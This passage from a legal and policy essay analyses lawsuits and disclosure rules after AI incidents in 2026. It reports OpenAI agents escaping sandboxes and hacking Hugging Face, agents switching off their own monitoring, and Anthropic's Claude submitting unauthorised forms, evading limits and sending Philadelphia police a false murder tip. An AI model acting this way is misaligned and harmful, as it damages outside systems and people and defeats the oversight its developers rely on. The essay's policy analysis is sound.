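OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since July, including publishing technical and independent reports. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models also got into other people's systems, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI promised more control than it had.

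SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or introduction. California could still use it indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law, one of the two laws it is suing under, covers "unlawful" business practices and lets the state base a claim on a violation of another statute. The allegation about internal policies would fit SB 53's requirement that a large developer follow its own framework, if those policies are part of that framework.

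### How consumer protection law reaches safety claims

The Unfair Competition Law also covers "fraudulent" practices. The state must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on the statement.

The Unfair Competition Law therefore has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception. If Wexcombe's engineers had examined the practice network carefully and still missed the firewall, SB 53 would probably excuse the false zero, but the Unfair Competition Law might not. A developer could respond that the legislature meant to protect reasonable statements from both laws. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that the Unfair Competition Law can't punish what another statute clearly permits, but an exception to one ban is probably not clear permission.

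A company's statement can be used against it even if it isn't an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued over press releases and letters in which Nike had denied mistreating workers at its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that these could count as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to promote its sales. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company's blog post about how it tests its models. The wording would matter, because a court could check a claim of "constant oversight" against staff records more easily than a claim that testing is "robust", which could mean almost anything.

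Federal law is similar. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The agency can also act against "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to use this power against a hotel company after hackers broke into its computers three times. The AI cases would stretch that precedent, because the company's own agents did the hacking and many of the victims weren't its customers.

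In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency is reportedly seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and plans to subpoena other organizations. A subpoena is a demand for information rather than an accusation. Even if the FTC found deception, it generally couldn't fine a company for a first offense. It would normally seek an order first, and could fine the company if it broke that order.

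The states moved faster. Two weeks after OpenAI's July announcement, 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Deleting logs after receiving such a letter can look like obstruction. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

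In California, each defendant could owe up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 losses of control, the two OpenAI entities would owe up to $400,000 in total. They could owe far more if it counted one per person, as the court did in the encyclopedia case. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction may worry the company more than either of these payments. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments.

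### Anthropic and the false police tip

OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, the company found transcripts that its review had missed. They revealed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic also disclosed. Without OpenAI's announcement, the four incidents might not have become public.

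On October 9, Anthropic published a report on less serious behavior. Its models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they shouldn't have, got around requirements for tokens or fees, and used short web addresses to evade other limits. Some of the websites involved belonged to government agencies. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the company withheld the organizations' names at the request of some of them.

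Officials supplied some of the names. The Philadelphia police said that on July 18 a Claude model had used a public website to send them a tip about an unsolved murder. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was running an automated test on randomly chosen websites. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description". The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. A State Department official said that a test model had also submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed.

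Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and met them the next day, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip was unacceptable.

They were counting from July, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between it and the call. The state AI laws count only from discovery, which was nine days before the call. A false tip that hurt nobody is almost certainly not a critical safety incident under any of these laws. If it were, nine days would meet California's 15-day limit but miss New York's 72-hour limit by six days.

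The police had good reason to care about the whole period, because a false tip can waste a detective's time whether or not the company knows about it. But the 72 days are evidence of poor monitoring, and only the other nine are evidence about Anthropic's candor. Adding them together is unwise if the aim is to get companies to disclose problems, because a developer that finds a six-month-old incident is already very late by that count and has little to lose by staying silent for another month.

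The tip appeared in a lawsuit five weeks later. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions the tip in its first paragraph, along with attempts to hack a university library and unauthorized access to an Australian health database and Georgia's vote counts. All four examples involve OpenAI or Anthropic, but the nonprofits also sued Google, Meta and SpaceX, so a company could be sued without having supplied any of the examples.

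### A demand from the White House

On the day of Anthropic's October report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development, announced that AI companies must notify anyone affected by an incident involving their models and fix the problem. Its leaders told Axios this was "not optional" and a critical national security obligation.

The White House doesn't appear to have named a law that requires AI companies to report incidents. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the Axios report didn't specify how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that refused. No general federal statute seems to impose this duty on AI developers, and a White House statement can't create it on its own. Companies may comply anyway, since the government is a large customer and can put pressure on them in other ways.

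The missing legal basis could affect the credit a company receives, because prosecutors might not count an incident report as voluntary if the demand is binding. If the demand isn't binding, a company that stays silent hasn't broken this rule.

### Whether lawsuits silence the next company

Suppose a developer finds that its agents can switch off their own monitoring, and nobody outside the company knows. Its lawyer has read that California quoted a similar finding by OpenAI in a lawsuit, and advises the company to fix the problem quietly. If the company does so, other developers with the same weakness don't learn of it.

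Under the earlier formula for honest errors, offsetting this effect could require a much larger penalty for concealment. If coming forward adds $10 million to a developer's expected legal costs, and the chance of outside exposure is 20 percent, the penalty has to rise by $50 million to keep disclosure worthwhile. If exposure would bring the same lawsuit, the lawsuit would account for only $10 million of that increase.

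Nike's conduct after the *Kasky* ruling suggests that companies may disclose less when their statements can be used against them. Nike said it would not publish its next corporate responsibility report externally, and blamed the case. The parties settled in 2003, but Nike didn't publish another report until 2005, when it included a list of its suppliers' factories. One company's reaction isn't much evidence, and Nike also wanted to show that the ruling was harmful.

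However, a state can fairly say that a disclosure doesn't excuse the conduct it discloses. Hugging Face was hacked regardless of what OpenAI published afterwards, and it never agreed to give up its protection in exchange for a candid account. If an honest blog post barred a lawsuit, a developer could spend less on its sandbox and avoid being sued by publishing a post after each escape. California also accuses OpenAI of making misleading assurances *before* the attack, and nothing the company wrote in July or August could make those assurances true.

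Events since July give some support to both arguments. In September, when several states were already investigating, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised in it to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The findings that California later quoted came out after the framework. Anthropic published its October report when it could see what had happened to OpenAI. Legal pressure didn't silence either company, and may have made both more open.

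But both companies were already under scrutiny, so they could expect investigators to find a lot anyway. A developer that nobody is investigating has more to lose by disclosing first, and if it stays silent, researchers have no disclosure to count. Reuters also reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Some of those delays may have been due to slow detection, like most of the delay in Philadelphia.

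Using a company's disclosure against it probably discourages future disclosures more when no one else knew the facts. Hugging Face had discovered the attack before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, and suing over it shouldn't discourage many future disclosures. The October finding about disabled monitoring is different because only OpenAI could have reported it. California may have had good reasons to quote that finding, since it bears on whether the danger continues, but it is still the part of the case most likely to make another company's lawyers nervous about disclosing.

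A court can also hold a company liable without using everything it has said. Under California's existing rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use safety measures taken after an event to prove that the defendant was negligent, because allowing this might discourage repairs. The rule has exceptions, and it doesn't protect the defendant's description of what happened. It might therefore stop a plaintiff from using OpenAI's improved sandboxes to prove negligence, but not from using its July announcement.

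### What confidentiality protects

New York's AI law exempts critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist or competitor can't get them through a records request. California's AI law has a similar exemption.

The act's confidentiality clause gives a developer little protection from a lawsuit. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office that receives the reports may pass them to other government bodies and must *consider* sending them to the attorney general, who can sue. The act does not bar using a report as evidence, and it preserves remedies under other laws. A Wexcombe lawyer who read the whole act would assume that the attorney general's staff could have an incident report by the end of the week, though one who read only the confidentiality clause might think the report was safe to file.

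New York's confidentiality clause also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its exemption covers summaries of the risks of internal use sent "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature must have intended, and the office has a separate duty to limit access to the summaries.

Confidentiality covers only what developers send through the official channel. The false police tip didn't qualify for that channel, and most of OpenAI's 80 losses of control may not have either, because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow. A company that volunteers information about smaller incidents therefore gets less protection than one that files a required report about a disaster.

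Congress has given much stronger protection to reports of cyber incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 generally forbids federal, state and local authorities to base an enforcement action on information obtained solely from a company's report under the act. It also keeps the report itself out of evidence in court. An investigator who learns of the incident in another way can still use the company's underlying logs to build a case. However, the act is mainly for organizations that have suffered a cyberattack, and a developer whose agents carried one out has a weaker claim to sympathy.

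### The bargain offered to pilots

Aviation regulators have been working on the same problem since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after making much the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

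In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program for reporting mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The program, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received about two million reports.

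The FAA promises not to use these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. It can still act on evidence from elsewhere, such as radar records or a controller's complaint. In that case it may find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
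- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

Accidents and crimes fall outside the program altogether, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with the names attached.

These terms would treat the 2026 incidents differently from one another. The attack on Hugging Face did harm and would have been a crime if a human had done it, so it resembles the cases that the aviation program excludes. California could sue over it under an AI version of that program. The false police tip looks more like a near miss. Anthropic reported it nine days after finding it, just inside the limit, but the police could cite the words "should have" to argue that decent monitoring would have caught it in July.

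If Wexcombe's engineer reported the broken firewall on April 11, Wexcombe would probably qualify, unless its February warning made the error look like more than an accident. The regulator could still record that the card was wrong, but it couldn't impose a fine.

This bargain doesn't give either side of the argument everything it wants. Pilots no longer have to fear that their own report will convict them, but they don't get immunity for crashing. The waiver also doesn't protect an airline that lies to passengers about its safety record. Any similar scheme for AI would still allow California's claim that OpenAI misled the public, even if the state had to prove it without the company's incident reports.

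Some of the FAA program's success would be hard to copy in AI. The program mainly protects individuals, and an engineer at an AI company has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator. The promise of protection also binds only the FAA, while an AI developer faces 50 state attorneys general, the FTC and private plaintiffs. One state office could not make such a promise for the others, so the strongest version would need an act of Congress.

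Anonymity would be harder still, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A report that "a crew misread the altitude on approach" could come from any of thousands of pilots, but a report that "several hundred agents attacked a platform that hosts AI models" would have identified OpenAI to anyone who followed the industry. NASA's method of removing names could work for small incidents common to many labs, such as a sandbox with the wrong settings or an agent that fills in a form it shouldn't. For larger incidents, a developer would have to rely on limits to how officials could use its report.
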